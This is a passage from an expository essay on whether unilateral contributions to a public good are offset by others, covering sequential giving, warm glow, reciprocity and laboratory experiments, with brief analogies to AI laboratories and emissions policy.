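Zagonari extended Hoel's question to governments that adjust their emissions over time. He found that when one country is indifferent to the environment, acting separately can produce less pollution than cooperation, but only if the other country cares a great deal about future generations and has little bargaining power.

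### Moving first

So far, the party that gives more does so out of conviction. Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods*, found that a calculating party would give less if it could commit first and let the others respond.

Suppose that A announces his gift before B decides, and B then responds optimally. For each dollar that A withholds, B adds 50 cents, so A has a dollar more to spend and loses only 50 cents' worth of light. At the Nash equilibrium, A values a dollar of light and a dollar of private spending equally, so he gains by giving less. With $100 each, A does best by giving nothing. B then gives $50, and the fund holds $50 instead of $66.7. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, A is better off because his extra private spending outweighs the somewhat dimmer light, and B is worse off.

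The general condition, stated by Schwerhoff and colleagues, is that a leader who foresees the others' response will contribute until the cost of his last unit equals the benefit of one more unit of the public good, multiplied by the fraction of his unit that the others do not offset. If they would offset all of it, he has no reason to contribute.

Varian proves that whenever both goods are normal for two parties who give in sequence, the first mover never gives more than he would in the simultaneous game, and the total is never larger. Ley adds that the second mover never gives less. A small transfer between two contributors still does not change the total, so neutrality also holds in the sequential game.

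Sturm and Weimann's example extends the result to five countries. When country 1 moves first and has no extra benefit h, it abates about 18 units instead of 30, and the total falls from 218 to 211. Even with the extra benefit, it abates only about 25, less than a country without that benefit would abate if all five moved at once.

The order of moves can matter as well as the timing. Of the owners without income effects, A wants a $60 light and B a $40 one. If A goes first, he gives nothing, B pays $40, and the fund is $20 smaller than in the simultaneous game. If B goes first, he also gives nothing, but A then pays the full $60. Varian advises letting the party that cares least go first to protect the total. That party would also pay the most to go first, because it gains more by free-riding on someone who will give a lot. If the party that cares most goes first, it still pays for everything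 only if the other cares much less. Here, B would have to want a light of less than about $22.

If A gives first and doesn't know how much B values the light, he gives even less. Any dollar he gives might only replace one that B would have given anyway, so he discounts its benefit by the probability that it does.

Varian's result depends on B making up part of what A withheld, which is his best response once A has committed. B might prefer to threaten to give nothing unless A gives his share, but A would have no reason to believe him if B cared only about the light and his own money. But in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, a laboratory test of Varian's model, some late contributors punished low early gifts by giving less than their best response, and the predicted advantage of moving first did not appear.

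Varian also noted that a self-interested party would pay part of the cost of the other's gifts to raise the total. A dollar of light costs A a dollar if he gives it himself, but only ten cents if B gives it with a 10 per cent subsidy from A.

Suppose each owner has $100, their tastes are the same, and they choose their gifts at the same time once the subsidy is set. The 10 per cent subsidy then raises the fund from $66.7 to about $69. This is less than the $5 rise from A's extra gift of $10, but the subsidy leaves A better off than he started, with more light and slightly more money for himself. B ends up worse off, because he gives about $42 instead of $33.3 and the subsidy covers only $4.2 of it.

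B therefore has a reason to offer A a subsidy in return. Varian shows that if the owners have no income effects and both choose their subsidy rates freely, the fund reaches its efficient size. If their tastes are identical, each pays half the cost of the other's gifts.

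## Assumptions whose failure weakens or reverses the offset

When one of the assumptions behind neutrality fails, the crowding-out rate can change, and it may even turn negative or rise above 1.

### Warm glow

Warr's proof assumes that contributors don't care whose money is in the fund. Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, supposed that people also enjoy giving, and called this enjoyment a warm glow. A person's satisfaction becomes u(x, G, g), where x is his private spending, G is the fund and g is his own gift. A dollar he gives raises both G and g, while a dollar from someone else raises only G. The two are no longer perfect substitutes, so Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, concluded that crowding out is incomplete.

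Suppose two owners, A and B, each have $100 and get satisfaction ln x + ln G + ½ ln g, where x is the money an owner keeps, G is the total in the fund, and g is his own gift. The last term is the warm glow from giving. Each gives $50, so the fund holds $100. If A commits to another $10, B cuts his gift by only about $1.30, whereas an owner without the warm glow would cut his by $5.

The warm glow also breaks neutrality for taxes. Suppose the government takes $10 from each owner and spends it on the light. If both then gave $10 less, their private spending and the fund would return to their old levels. But B's gift would fall to $40, and he would miss the pleasure of giving the last $10. So both owners cut their gifts by only about $7.20, and the fund rises to $105.50.

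Transfers can also change the total if people differ in how much they enjoy giving. Suppose A cares only about the total while B keeps his warm glow. When $10 moves from B to A, A gives $8.77 more. B cuts his gift by only $7.55 because he is reluctant to give it up, so the fund grows by about $1.20. This is an instance of Andreoni's 1990 result that a transfer from less to more altruistic people raises the total, where the more altruistic are those who care more about the total than about their own part in it.

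In theory, warm glow does not always weaken the offset. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, note that people give more in response to others' gifts if a larger fund makes them enjoy their own giving much more. If it makes them enjoy giving much less, they can withdraw more than a dollar for each dollar that others add.

### Large populations

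Andreoni argued against the assumption that people care about a public good only through its total supply. He began by proving, in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), that under this assumption the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the population grows.

In the lighthouse example, suppose incomes range evenly from $0 to $200, and each owner gives only if he has more for himself than there is in the fund. With 100 owners, the fund settles at about $174, and only the 13 per cent of owners with incomes above that give anything. With 10,000 owners, the fund is about $197 and 1.4 per cent give. With a million, 0.14 per cent give. The fund can never reach $200, however many owners there are, because at that level even the richest owner would give nothing.

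Actual charitable giving does not fit this model. Andreoni cited two national surveys in which more than 85 per cent of households gave to charity. He judged that the model had "little, if any, predictive power" and that economists had to add other motives for giving.

With warm glow, people who would otherwise give nothing to a huge fund still give something, because they enjoy giving. Warm glow also changes how the offset depends on the number of people. In the table, everyone has $100 and an outsider adds one dollar to the fund. The first column of results is for owners who care only about the total, and the second uses the satisfaction function with the ½ ln g term.

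| Number of givers | Offset without warm glow | Offset with warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 cents | 25 cents |
| 10 | 91 cents | 10 cents |
| 1,000 | 99.9 cents | 0.1 cents |

Adding givers increases the offset because more people each cut back a little. But it also makes the fund larger, so another dollar in it matters less to each giver, which reduces the offset. With 1,000 warm-glow owners, the fund holds about $33,400, and they give almost entirely for the pleasure of giving.

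Ribar and Wilhelm proved that as the number of givers grows without limit, the offset tends to zero or to 100 per cent, except in a knife-edge case. It tends to zero if the first dollar a person gives always brings him a gain that doesn't fade as the fund grows. They consider this condition weak and plausible. So the same people could offset a good deal in a group of four and almost nothing as donors to a national charity. A few governments or AI developers are closer to the group of four.

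### Private incomes and unequal costs

People who don't know each other's incomes must decide how much to give based on what they expect others to give. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) analyses this case for a family of preferences in which only the average expected gift matters. As when incomes are known, an outside gift raises the total by less than the amount given, because everyone who was giving cuts back and some people with low incomes stop giving. A fixed tax is still offset dollar for dollar if it falls on people who would give at any income they might have, both before and after the tax.

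If the tax is a percentage of income, the offset may not be exact. Such a tax takes more from an owner in a good year than in a bad one, so it narrows the range of his possible incomes. If his giving rises faster and faster with income, he does most of his giving in very good years, and narrowing the range lowers his average gift. The government's contribution then crowds out more than its own amount. If his giving rises more and more slowly with income, the offset is less than full, and if it rises at a constant rate, the offset is exact.

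These effects can be tiny. In Barbieri and Malueg's example, two people each have an income of 1, 1.5 or 2 with equal probability, and a tax of about 6.7 per cent pays for the public contribution. Their figures imply a crowding-out rate of 1.0015 when giving rises with income at an increasing rate, and 0.9987 when it rises at a decreasing rate. The theorem fails under this sort of private information but is still a reasonable approximation. Private information could matter more in other cases, since Barbieri and Malueg also report that Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky found that neutrality fails easily when people don't know how much others value the good.

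Differences in contributors' costs have larger effects. Suppose a unit of light costs A $1 and costs B, who owns an oil business, 80 cents. Each has $100, and they value light and private spending equally. A supplies 25 units and B supplies 50. If $10 moves from A to B, the total rises from 75 units to 75.8, because B can buy more light with the same money. Moving $10 the other way lowers the total by the same amount.

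The offset stays the same in units. If either owner commits to ten more units, the other cuts back by five. But the cost of the five extra units depends on who leads, because A's light costs $1 per unit and B's costs 80 cents. When A leads, he spends $10 and B saves $4, for a net cost of $6. When B leads, he spends $8 and A saves $5, for a net cost of $3. The total is higher when A leads because his more expensive light replaces some of B's.

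Barbieri and Malueg also let people's costs be private. In their example, widening the range of possible costs from almost no spread to between half and one and a half times the average raises expected gifts by about 1.5 per cent, because people with low costs increase their gifts by more than people with high costs reduce theirs.

Contributors as large as countries can also affect prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if countries account for how their contributions change the relative prices of private goods, even when the countries are identical.

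### When contributions do not add up

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot), rather than on the sum of all contributions.

Suppose the shipowners keep their warehouses on a low island, and each has to wall off half the shore. The sea comes in over the lower wall, so the protection equals the smaller of the two sums they spend. With $100 each and the same tastes as before, B's best response is to match whatever A spends, up to $50. Any equal pair of contributions up to $50 each is a Nash equilibrium, so they may each be spending only $30. If A then commits to $50, B also raises his spending to $50, and both are better off. B adds a dollar for each dollar A adds, so the crowding-out rate is −1.

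B raises his contribution in response to A's only as far as he can afford to. If he had $60, he would stop at $30, and A's extra $20 would add no protection. The crowding-out rate would be 0, although in the lighthouse fund a rate of 0 would mean that the whole contribution added to the public good.

In the best-shot case, suppose each owner puts up his own lamp and captains steer by the brighter one. In one equilibrium, A spends $50 and B spends nothing. If A spends $10 more, the light improves by $10 and B still spends nothing. But if B commits to a $30 lamp, A prefers keeping his money and using B's light to spending $50 on a brighter one, so he puts up no lamp. The light falls from $50 to $30, a crowding-out rate of about 1.7. A $20 lamp from B would be too dim for A to rely on, so A would still spend $50 and the light would not change. B can improve the light only by spending more than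 $50.

Which case applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model the hazards of the laboratories add up, as contributions to the lighthouse fund do. If the danger came mainly from the least careful laboratory, a careful one would be in the position of A with his higher wall, and slowing down would do little unless the other laboratory slowed down too.

### A first move as a signal

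People can also learn from others' contributions. Suppose the owners are unsure how dangerous the rocks are. They value light as much as private spending if the danger is serious, and half as much if it is mild. If they think both are equally likely, each gives about $27, and the fund holds about $55.

A then surveys the rocks, finds the danger serious and commits to $40. If B learned nothing from this, he would cut his gift by $7, to $20. But if he concludes that the danger must be serious, he gives $30 instead. That conclusion adds $10 to his gift, which more than offsets the cut.

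B has good reason to believe A, because if the survey had found a mild danger, A would have done better to give nothing and let B pay for the light than to spend $40 misleading him. On these numbers, the smallest first gift that convinces B is about $28. B learns nothing more from a larger gift, and he offsets half of each extra dollar as usual.

This kind of leadership goes back to a 1998 article by Benjamin Hermalin. In Brandt's summary, Hermalin's leader is better informed than the others and makes a costly effort to convince them that effort is worthwhile. In Brandt's own model, a country pays to find out whether cutting emissions is cheap. It cannot prove what it has found, and every country would like the others to believe that cutting is cheap. A country that has found low costs therefore cuts so deeply that a country with high costs would lose by imitating it. The others infer that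 cutting is cheap for them too, and cut more. Unlike the country in Hoel's model, Brandt's leads because it benefits from doing so.

The result requires costs to be similar across countries. Windmills might meet this condition, since if one country can connect them to its grid cheaply, other windy countries probably can too. If costs are unrelated, the incentive reverses. A country gains from seeming to have high costs, because others will make up for what it leaves undone, so it cuts emissions less to signal that its costs are high.

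Brandt also warns that the country most likely to lead is the one that expects the strongest response from the others. Because the highest of several estimates is probably too high, leaders may tend to get a weaker response than they expected, even when the mechanism works.

*Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup 2013) considers a country that cuts emissions before negotiations, when other countries do not know how much pollution harms it. The early cut shows that the harm is severe, and all the countries then agree to larger reductions, so total emissions fall. Hoel reached the opposite conclusion about cutting before talks. But Brandt and Nannerup assume that negotiators respond to evidence of high damage by agreeing to deeper cuts. In harder bargaining, the other countries might treat the same evidence as a sign that the leading country badly needs a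 deal, and offer less.

### Technology spillovers

In Brandt's model, the leader reveals that cutting emissions is already cheap. A leader can also make it cheaper by paying for research or early factories whose results others can copy. Golombek and Hoel (2004) found in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* that other countries may then cut more as well.

A small change to the earlier emissions formula shows when this happens. As before, b is how fast a country's benefit from another unit of abatement falls, and c is how fast its cost of another unit rises. Let s be the amount by which each unit of the leader's abatement lowers the follower's cost of its next unit. The follower abates until benefit equals cost, so when the leader abates one more unit, the follower changes its own abatement by

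(s − b)/(b + c).

Without spillovers, the follower's response to each unit of the leader's effort is −b/(b + c), the free-riding response. With b = 1 and c = 6, the proportions in Sturm and Weimann's example, the follower withdraws a seventh of a unit. If the spillover s is 1, the follower doesn't react, and if s = 2, it adds a seventh of a unit. Spillovers therefore reverse the offset only if the leader's effort lowers the follower's cost of doing more faster than it lowers the value of doing more. An effort that others can't copy, such as closing a factory, doesn't lower the follower's cost.

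### Reciprocity

Some people give more when others do because they think it fair. Robert Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, proposed that a person is obliged to give a certain amount if everyone else in the group gives at least that much and the person would want everyone, themselves included, to do so.

Two shipowners, A and B, have $100 each and would both like everyone to give $50. So if A raises his gift from $33.3 to $43.3, B is obliged to do the same, and the crowding-out rate is −1. In a larger group, one member's extra gift has less effect because each person's obligation depends on the smallest gift among the others. If one of ten owners gives $10 more, each of the other nine still sees eight people giving $9.1 and doesn't have to raise his own gift. None of them may be the first to cut his gift either, so the crowding-out rate can be 0, compared with 0.9 in the free-riding model.

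A looser kind of matching spreads further. Suppose each of the nine owners besides A raises his gift by 80 per cent of any rise in the average gift of the other owners, including A. If A gives $10 more, each of the nine at first gives 89 cents more. They then respond to one another's increases until each is giving about $3.08 more, which adds about $27.70 to A's $10. By the same arithmetic, the fund loses about $37.70 if A gives $10 less.

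A person who dislikes inequality may give more when A gives more, since A's contribution leaves A poorer than him. *Motives for Giving* (2010) tries to separate altruism, warm glow, reciprocity and inequality aversion by examining how participants in two classic experiments reacted to others' choices.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can make others give more, so an increase in others' gifts doesn't show which one is responsible. To test for warm glow, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues look at whether the offset shrinks as others give more. It need not shrink if people care only about the total. The table lists a similar distinguishing observation for each mechanism.

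| Mechanism | Effect on the offset | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | Usually smaller | The offset shrinks as others give more |
| Large population, concern only for the total | Nearly full | The share of people who give falls towards zero as the group grows |
| Private incomes | Partial for an outside gift; slightly below, at or above full for a proportional tax | A fixed tax and a proportional tax that raise the same sum lead to different totals |
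| Unequal costs | Unchanged in units, but the total depends on who holds the money | Moving money to the cheaper supplier raises the total |
| Weakest link | Reversed, up to what others can afford | Contributions bunch at one level, and others match a rise |
| Best shot | None, or more than full | One party supplies everything and stops when another starts |
| Signal of danger or low cost | Smaller or reversed | Others follow an informed leader, but not once they know the facts themselves |
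| Technology spillovers | Smaller, and reversed if strong | Others' costs fall after the leader acts |
| Reciprocity | Smaller or reversed | Others follow a cut as well as a rise, although they have learned nothing and their costs are the same |

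## Laboratory experiments on crowding out and on leading by example

Researchers can put people in the shipowners' position in a laboratory by paying them according to a formula. Participants get tokens, which they can keep or put into a common fund, and their earnings depend on what they keep and on the size of the fund. If they want to earn as much as possible, they value their own gifts only for what these add to the fund, as Warr's proof assumes. Researchers can also ensure that everyone knows everyone else's resources, that a token does the same good whoever gives it, and that nobody can avoid a tax.

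The assumption that everyone gives something is harder to satisfy. The payoff formula has to make it worthwhile to give some tokens but not all, which economists call an interior equilibrium. Andreoni (1993) noted in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* that the standard experiment of the time had no such equilibrium. Its participants earned most by giving nothing, however much the others gave, so a tax had no self-interested gifts to displace.

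### A tax on groups of three

Andreoni put participants in groups of three and gave each seven tokens a round. A printed table listed their earnings for every combination of their own tokens and the other two players' total. If the others gave six tokens in total, a player earned 49 cents by giving nothing, 61 cents by giving three tokens and 38 cents by giving all seven. If the others gave eight, the best response dropped from three tokens to two. The only Nash equilibrium was three tokens each, which paid everyone 61 cents. Six each would have paid everyone $1.09, but a player who expected the others to give that much could have made $2.10 by giving nothing.

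Other participants played the same game after a tax of two tokens each, which went into the fund. Andreoni built the tax into the table by removing the options below two tokens and relabelling the rest to start from zero, so participants never saw it as a tax. The equilibrium was still three tokens each, now two in tax and one voluntary. If crowding out is complete, the average contribution including the tax should therefore be the same in both groups.

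Over 20 rounds, the 36 untaxed participants gave 2.78 tokens on average, and the 36 taxed participants gave 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised the average contribution by 0.57 tokens, a crowding-out rate of 0.715. Players changed groups every four rounds, and the rate was 0.84 in the last round with each group.

People given a table of numbers may pick something near the middle, and the middle of the shortened table corresponds to a larger real contribution. To check this, Andreoni ran two more versions with 18 participants each. In one, participants saw the full-sized table with the forbidden options left blank and learned that they had to put in at least two tokens. In the other, he padded the shortened table with options that no sensible player would choose. Contributions averaged 3.35 and 3.50, about the same as under the tax.

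*An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) also objected that the tax forced some people to give two tokens when they would have given fewer. About 16 per cent of untaxed choices were zero or one. Raising these to two would lift the untaxed average by about 0.25 tokens, closing nearly half of the gap between the taxed and untaxed averages, and would put the crowding-out rate at about 0.8. The rest of the gap comes from people who gave more than they had to. Taxed participants contributed four or more tokens in 39 per cent of their choices, against 26 per cent for the untaxed.

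Andreoni took the result as consistent with warm glow, but he also gave another explanation. Some people are willing to cooperate but hate being exploited, and they risk less by giving four or five tokens when they know that everyone else must give at least two. A minimum that binds everybody would therefore encourage some people to go beyond it. One person's extra gift doesn't protect the others in this way, because it gives them no information about what the rest of the group will do.

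Later versions of the experiment mostly found something closer to full crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that a tax reduced voluntary contributions by almost its full amount. Chan, Godby and colleagues (2002), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two levels of tax, offered a wider range of choices and formed new groups every round. They could not reject full crowding out in two of their three comparisons, but rejected it in the one most like Andreoni's. According to Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, a 2012 experiment by Gronberg and three co-authors found a crowding-out rate of 0.90. In experiments that use a payoff table, then, a tax seems to displace between 70 and 100 per cent of its amount.

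All of these taxes apply regardless of what the players do. In *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, Hall studied a government that steps in only if volunteers fail. In his baseline game, the good is provided only if gifts reach a threshold, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. When he added a backup funded by compulsory taxes, people gave less, since holding back no longer put the good at risk. Hall regards this as a separate kind of crowding out, in addition to the usual one. It requires only the expectation that somebody will contribute, even if nobody has yet.

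### One giver, and the effect of words

Group games are imperfect tests of motive because participants may care about one another's earnings. In Bolton and Katok's example, each player cares about whichever is smaller, their own earnings or the average earnings of the other two. For such players, giving three, four or five voluntary tokens each is an equilibrium in Andreoni's game both with and without the tax. Voluntary giving could therefore fall by the full two tokens or rise by two with the tax, even though nobody feels any warm glow.

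They therefore removed the other contributors and ran the two-person test described in the first section, in which the giver starts with $18 and the partner with $2, or the giver with $15 and the partner with $5. Under full crowding out, people give $3 less in the second case, or nothing if they would have given less than $3 in the first. Penn State students made 42 decisions in the first case and 73 in the second, and moving $3 from giver to partner reduced giving by 73.7 per cent of that amount.

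The evidence against full displacement is weak. When Bolton and Katok compared the first case with only the 46 decisions made under identical procedures, they could not reject full displacement. They could reject it at the 5% level only after adding 27 decisions from sessions in which a coin flip had told participants beforehand whether their choice would count. Many participants also behaved as the theory predicts. A large group aimed for $10 each, giving $8 in the first case and $5 in the second.

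The wording of the task also affected how much people gave. In a nearly identical experiment published in 1995, the same researchers had described the task as a game between Player A and Player B. This time they called it a distribution task, in which money had been "provisionally distributed", and people gave much more. Their explanation is that behaviour which seems acceptable in a competition seems less so when sharing out money.

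Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, tested whether the description of the transfer affects crowding out. Participants chose a charity from a list and could give it part of their money. As before, the participant and the charity started with $18 and $2 or with $15 and $5. Some participants read only how much they and the charity had. Others read that they had received $20 and that the experimenters had taxed it and given the tax to the charity. Each choice led to the same earnings under both descriptions. The crowding-out rate was close to zero when the tax was not mentioned and nearly 1 when it was.

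No theory in which people care only about final amounts can explain this. Probably, people who hear about a tax count it as part of their own gift, while people who see only that the charity already has $5 do not. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues report that Eckel and colleagues took the results as support for pure warm glow, in which people care about their own giving and not about the charity's total. But telling people about a compulsory payment does not always have this effect. In Andreoni's version with an announced minimum, participants gave exactly as much on average as those whose tax he had hidden in the table.

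The plain description is probably the better guide to unilateral contributions, since nobody has taken the extra money from the people who respond to it. People also offset least under that description.

### Books for a child after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues came closer to measuring the response to somebody else's free gift. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had suffered serious fire damage. Each student had $40 or $46 and could spend any part of it on books for the child, which the Red Cross would hand over straight after the fire. A research foundation gave a fixed sum for the same child's books, and nobody else gave anything. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the experimenters carried out one at random.

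Two pairs of decisions mimic a $6 tax on the student that goes to the child. In the first pair, the student has $46 and the foundation gives $4, or the student has $40 and the foundation gives $10. In the second pair, the student's money falls by the same amount while the foundation's donation rises from $28 to $34. In two other comparisons, the student has $40 throughout and only the foundation's donation rises, which is the situation an owner faces when another owner gives more.

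For students who care only about the total, the offset formula gives a crowding-out rate of 1 − f when one contributor responds, where f is the propensity to contribute. The researchers could estimate f because some decisions differed only in the student's own money. The estimate was about 0.32 when the foundation gave little and 0.36 when it gave a lot.

| Foundation's donation rises | Rate when the student in effect pays the $6 | Rate when the $6 is free, predicted by 1 − f | Rate when the $6 is free, observed |
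|---|---|---|---|
| From $4 to $10 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| From $28 to $34 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the students behave almost exactly as the theory without warm glow predicts. They offset a tax in full and a free gift by about two thirds. In the second row, they offset less in both cases. The fall from 0.64 to 0.42 for the gift is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence of a decline for the tax is weaker (with no real decline, the probability of such a result is about 7 per cent).

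Warm glow implies this pattern because another book matters less to a child who already has plenty. A researcher who used only the smaller donations would have concluded that warm glow did not exist.

Warm glow was nevertheless a minor motive for most students. When the researchers fitted a satisfaction function to each student's choices, 37 of the 85 cared only about the books, 33 cared about both the books and their own giving, and eight cared only about their own giving. The other seven gave too uniformly to classify. In the function fitted to all the students together, warm glow makes up about 3 per cent of the weight on giving. Even this small share implies that a student with $40 would stop reacting to others' gifts once these passed about $62, though this is an extrapolation, since the experiment covered gifts only up to $34.

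### Moving income between contributors

Warr's own claim concerned transfers of income from one contributor to another. Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger tested it in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*. They redistributed income within groups without warning, making equal incomes unequal in some groups and unequal incomes equal in others, and compared these with groups whose incomes stayed the same. Total contributions did not change in either case, as the theorem implies.

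At the individual level, however, people who became poorer cut their gifts by less than the theorem predicts, and people who became richer raised theirs by less than predicted. Poor participants also exceeded their equilibrium contributions by more than rich ones did.

The unchanged total is therefore weaker support for the theorem than it seems. Suppose the two shipowners with $100 each ignore each other and always give a third of their income. They give $33.3 each. After $20 moves from A to B, A gives $26.7 and B gives $40, so the fund still holds $66.7. Each changes his gift by $6.7 instead of the $20 the theorem predicts, and the poorer owner gives more than his equilibrium amount. Their total would match the theorem's prediction in a transfer experiment, but they would offset only a third of a tax and none of each other's extra gifts. To learn whether people offset one another's gifts,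 we need experiments in which one contributor gives more and the others see it.

### When one contributor goes first

*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2010), the test of Varian's model mentioned earlier, has this feature. At the University of Nottingham, 192 students played 15 rounds in pairs, with a new partner drawn each round. Each partner had 17 tokens, and one, the keener player, got more out of the shared fund. If only one partner gave, the keener player would do best to give 15 tokens and the less keen player six.

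There are no income effects in this game, so the predicted crowding-out rate is 1, and whoever moves first should give nothing and let the other contribute. The table compares this prediction with what happened. Each point was worth a penny.

| Who moves first | Total tokens, predicted | Total tokens, observed | Keener player's points, predicted and observed | Less keen player's points, predicted and observed |
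|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 and 1,289 | 1,555 and 1,311 |
| Less keen player | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 and 1,293 | 1,555 and 1,269 |
| Keener player | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 and 1,203 | 890 and 1,228 |

As Varian predicted, total contributions were lower when the player who valued the public good more contributed first, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. That player earned 86 points less by going first than when both players contributed simultaneously.

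This happened because of how followers responded. When the less keen player led, the keener follower chose the most profitable response in only a quarter of the games. He gave less than that in 49 per cent of them, reducing his own earnings to hurt the leader, and more in the remaining 26 per cent. Most of the low contributions came after the leader gave two tokens or fewer. As players gained experience, followers punished more often and rewarded less.

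In a second version of the game, the less keen player wanted only two tokens, so the keener one should in theory contribute all 15 whatever the order of moves. Total contributions came close, averaging 14.3 tokens. When the less keen player led with little or nothing, followers again punished, and the two shared the contributions more evenly than predicted. When the keener player led, he contributed most of the tokens and the follower gave little or nothing, as expected. Followers could have evened out earnings here only by being generous to a generous leader, and they seldom were. The keener player earned 1,164 points as the leader and 1,321 as the follower. Both kinds of player earned the most when they moved second and the least when they moved first.

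This may be partly because followers give up less to punish a leader than to reward one. By the payoff formula for the second version, if the less keen player leads with nothing and the follower gives 10 tokens instead of 15, the follower loses about 34 points and the leader loses about 168. If the keener player leads with 15 and the less keen follower adds five tokens as a reward, the follower loses about 121 points and the leader gains about 218. The follower therefore gives up about 0.20 points for each point of punishment, but about 0.55 for each point of reward.

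The results depend on how different the players are. The Nottingham researchers set out to extend an earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund. In that experiment, the players valued the fund almost equally, so an equal split of the cost was easy to spot, and by the end the order of moves made hardly any difference. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players choose when to give. The players avoided the order in which the one who values the fund more moves first and commits to a low gift. They also tended to put off contributing, as one would expect when the first mover earns least.

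In these games, followers gave less than a stingy leader did and mostly free-rode on a generous one. A party that unilaterally contributes more is in the generous leader's position.

### Leading by example

Experiments on leadership are more encouraging. Most use the linear public goods game, which Yu and Kocher (2020) call the main workhorse of laboratory research on cooperation. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each. A token is worth $1 if kept, while a token given to a shared fund pays each of the four 40 cents. Giving a token costs the giver 60 cents and brings the group $1.60, whatever the others do. A person who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, although all four would be better off if everyone gave everything.

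In this game, a leader gives first, and the others see the gift before they decide. Güth and co-authors (2007) used this design. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled studies that compared it with a version in which everyone gives at once. Groups with a leader contributed more, and their members' gifts were more coordinated. The gain did not fade over the rounds.

Eichenseer's (2023) meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, also found that leaders significantly raise total contributions. Followers gave on average about 79 per cent of what the leader gave, so leaders gained less than followers. Only a small proportion of people were willing to lead, though leaders were usually not worse off for it.

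In the example, if the leader gives 10 tokens and the three followers give 7.9 each, the fund holds 33.7 tokens and pays everyone about $13.50. The leader ends up with $23.50 and each follower with $25.60. If nobody had given, each would have had $20. If only the leader had given, he would have had $14. He breaks even when each follower gives half as much as he does, and in larger groups a smaller share is enough. Comparing his earnings with those in a group where nobody gives somewhat overstates his gain from leading, because people in these games usually give something even without a leader.

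The 79 per cent compares levels of giving, so it does not give a crowding-out rate. A follower who gives eight tokens whatever the leader does also matches 80 per cent of a 10-token gift. If each of three followers gave 79 cents more for every dollar the leader added, the rate would be about −2.4, meaning that together they would add about $2.40 to each of his dollars. Comparing groups with and without a leader is safer, and that comparison shows crowding in but gives no single rate.

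In the recent experiment *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information*, groups contributed most under a pro-social leader, meaning one who puts weight on other people's earnings. This makes it harder to rely on example, because the people most willing to lead well may not be the ones who move first.

### Why followers behave differently in the two kinds of game

The two sets of experiments differ mainly in what a selfish follower would do. In the linear game, a token in the fund always pays 40 cents, so a selfish follower gives nothing however much the leader gives, and the leader's gift has no selfish contribution to crowd out. The only followers who respond are those who like to match, and they give more when the leader gives more.

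In a game with an interior equilibrium, each further token contributed is worth less as the fund grows. A selfish follower therefore gives less when the leader gives more, while a follower who matches the leader gives more.

Suppose half of all people are selfish and the other half give 80 cents more for each extra dollar a leader gives. The leader gives $10 more, and one randomly drawn follower responds.

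| Type of game | Selfish follower | Matching follower | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No change | Up $8 | Up $4 |
| Interior, with f = 1/2 | Down $5 | Up $8 | Up $1.50 |
| Interior, without income effects | Down $10 | Up $8 | Down $1 |

The same people produce crowding in or crowding out, depending on the payoffs the experimenter chose. The share of selfish people in real groups may differ, and some followers mix both motives, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact shares.

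Anyone applying results from leadership experiments should therefore check whether the public good loses marginal value as more of it accumulates. This happens with the fund in the shipowners' example and with abatement in Sturm and Weimann's five-country emissions design, where a self-interested country would respond to a leader by abating less. If safety from advanced AI works in the same way, the evidence from linear games overstates how far rivals would follow a leader.

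The source of the extra money also differs. In tax experiments, the researcher moves the money, so nobody makes a sacrifice that others might admire or feel bound to repay. A leader pays from his own earnings, which should make followers more willing to match him, but followers in Nottingham saw a leader's sacrifice and seldom rewarded it.

### Small stakes, short games and students

The stakes in these experiments were small. Andreoni's participants earned an average of $13.36 for an hour and 40 minutes, and the Nottingham students earned £12.69 for 75 minutes. A follower who gave up 34 pence to punish a stingy leader paid little for the satisfaction. It is hard to say whether people would punish as often if it cost them a month's income, or whether a government would do so if it weakened its own security.

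The games were also short, partly by design. The researchers reshuffled groups and kept players anonymous so that nobody would give merely to build a reputation, which is the right way to test a model of a single decision. States and large companies, however, know their rivals and deal with them for years. Repeated dealings could strengthen matching, since a follower who cuts back today may suffer for it later, but they could also give a free rider more time to learn that the leader will keep contributing anyway.

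We also don't know where behaviour would settle. Andreoni conceded that his tax might only have changed how fast people moved towards the equilibrium, and crowding out was closer to complete in the last round with each group. In Nottingham the total settled after about five rounds, but punishing and rewarding were still changing at the end.

Almost all the participants were students, and Andreoni recruited his from economics courses. Participants decided alone, with money the experimenter had just given them. Chief executives and ministers decide on behalf of people who may object to paying for others, and have advisers to work out the best response, which the students had to find in a table. Both differences might bring their behaviour closer to the selfish prediction, though none of these experiments tested that.

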